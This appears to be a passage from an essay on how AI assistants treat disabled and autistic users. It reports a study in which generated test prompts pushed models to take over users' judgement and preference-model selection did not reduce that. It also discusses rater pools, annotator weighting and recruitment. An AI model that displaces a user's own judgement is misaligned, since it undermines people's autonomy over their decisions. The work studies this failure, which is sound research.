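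Preference models may not stop AI systems from taking over users' judgement. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test prompts designed to make a model do this, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to succeed. They generated up to 32 replies to each and had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, choose the best. On these artificial prompts, choosing from more replies neither reduced nor substantially increased the share that took over the user's judgement.

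Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant should help users clarify their values instead of supplying its own. They make an exception for acute crises, when they think immediate safety should come first. On their rating scale, conversations score best for value judgements when the assistant offers several perspectives and leaves the judgement to the user.

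That ideal fits poorly with the preferences of Jang's participants, who wanted direct answers and disliked the adviser who asked what they wanted. On Sharma and colleagues' scale, regularly delegating significant decisions and asking "what should I do" counts as a moderate risk to the user's actions. An autistic worker who asks ChatGPT how to handle every conflict with a colleague might therefore look dependent, although he may know exactly what he wants and need help only with the wording. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to others is not bad in itself and that they don't want to pathologise it. But to distinguish this worker from a dependent user, a chatbot would need evidence of whether the user would, on reflection, endorse relying on it this way, and a single conversation may not provide that.

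### Giving affected people a larger say

Developers could start by changing who rates the examples. Phutane and colleagues cite work by Goyal and others, who recruited "specialized rater pools" of African American or queer raters and found that their labels improved models that detect toxic language. Separate pools avoid a majority vote, which a small group nearly always loses. Developers would still have to choose which members of the group to recruit, and the differences between disabled raters in India and in the United States show that this choice can change the result.

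A second method keeps a mixed pool of raters but gives some more weight. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* uses labels that give extra weight to annotators who are autistic or who hold accepting attitudes towards autism. Giving autistic people extra weight is reasonable because they may notice insults that others miss. Giving people extra weight for accepting attitudes is harder to defend, because it treats agreement with one side of the dispute as a qualification for judging it. Psychiatrists do something similar when they treat a patient's agreement with the diagnosis as a sign of insight.

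Developers can also give a trained model examples of a group's judgements along with each question, without retraining it. This takes little effort, but Rizvi and colleagues found that it did little to bring the four models they tested closer to autistic people's views. Larger models might make better use of the examples.

Smith and colleagues merged their annotators' work by keeping any phrase that at least two people had independently marked for a similar reason, so that a small minority could not be outvoted. But the merged notes can look more unanimous than the annotators were. Agreement among the annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, depending on the disability. A model could instead show writers the disagreement, for example that some autistic people call themselves "aspies" and others object to the word.

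None of these methods helps people who are never recruited. Smith and colleagues found participants through a survey website and required all of them to have at least a bachelor's degree, including those who judged the story about a person with an intellectual or learning disability. Many people with an intellectual disability could not have taken part, so a developer who trained a model on these judgements would still not know what those people thought.
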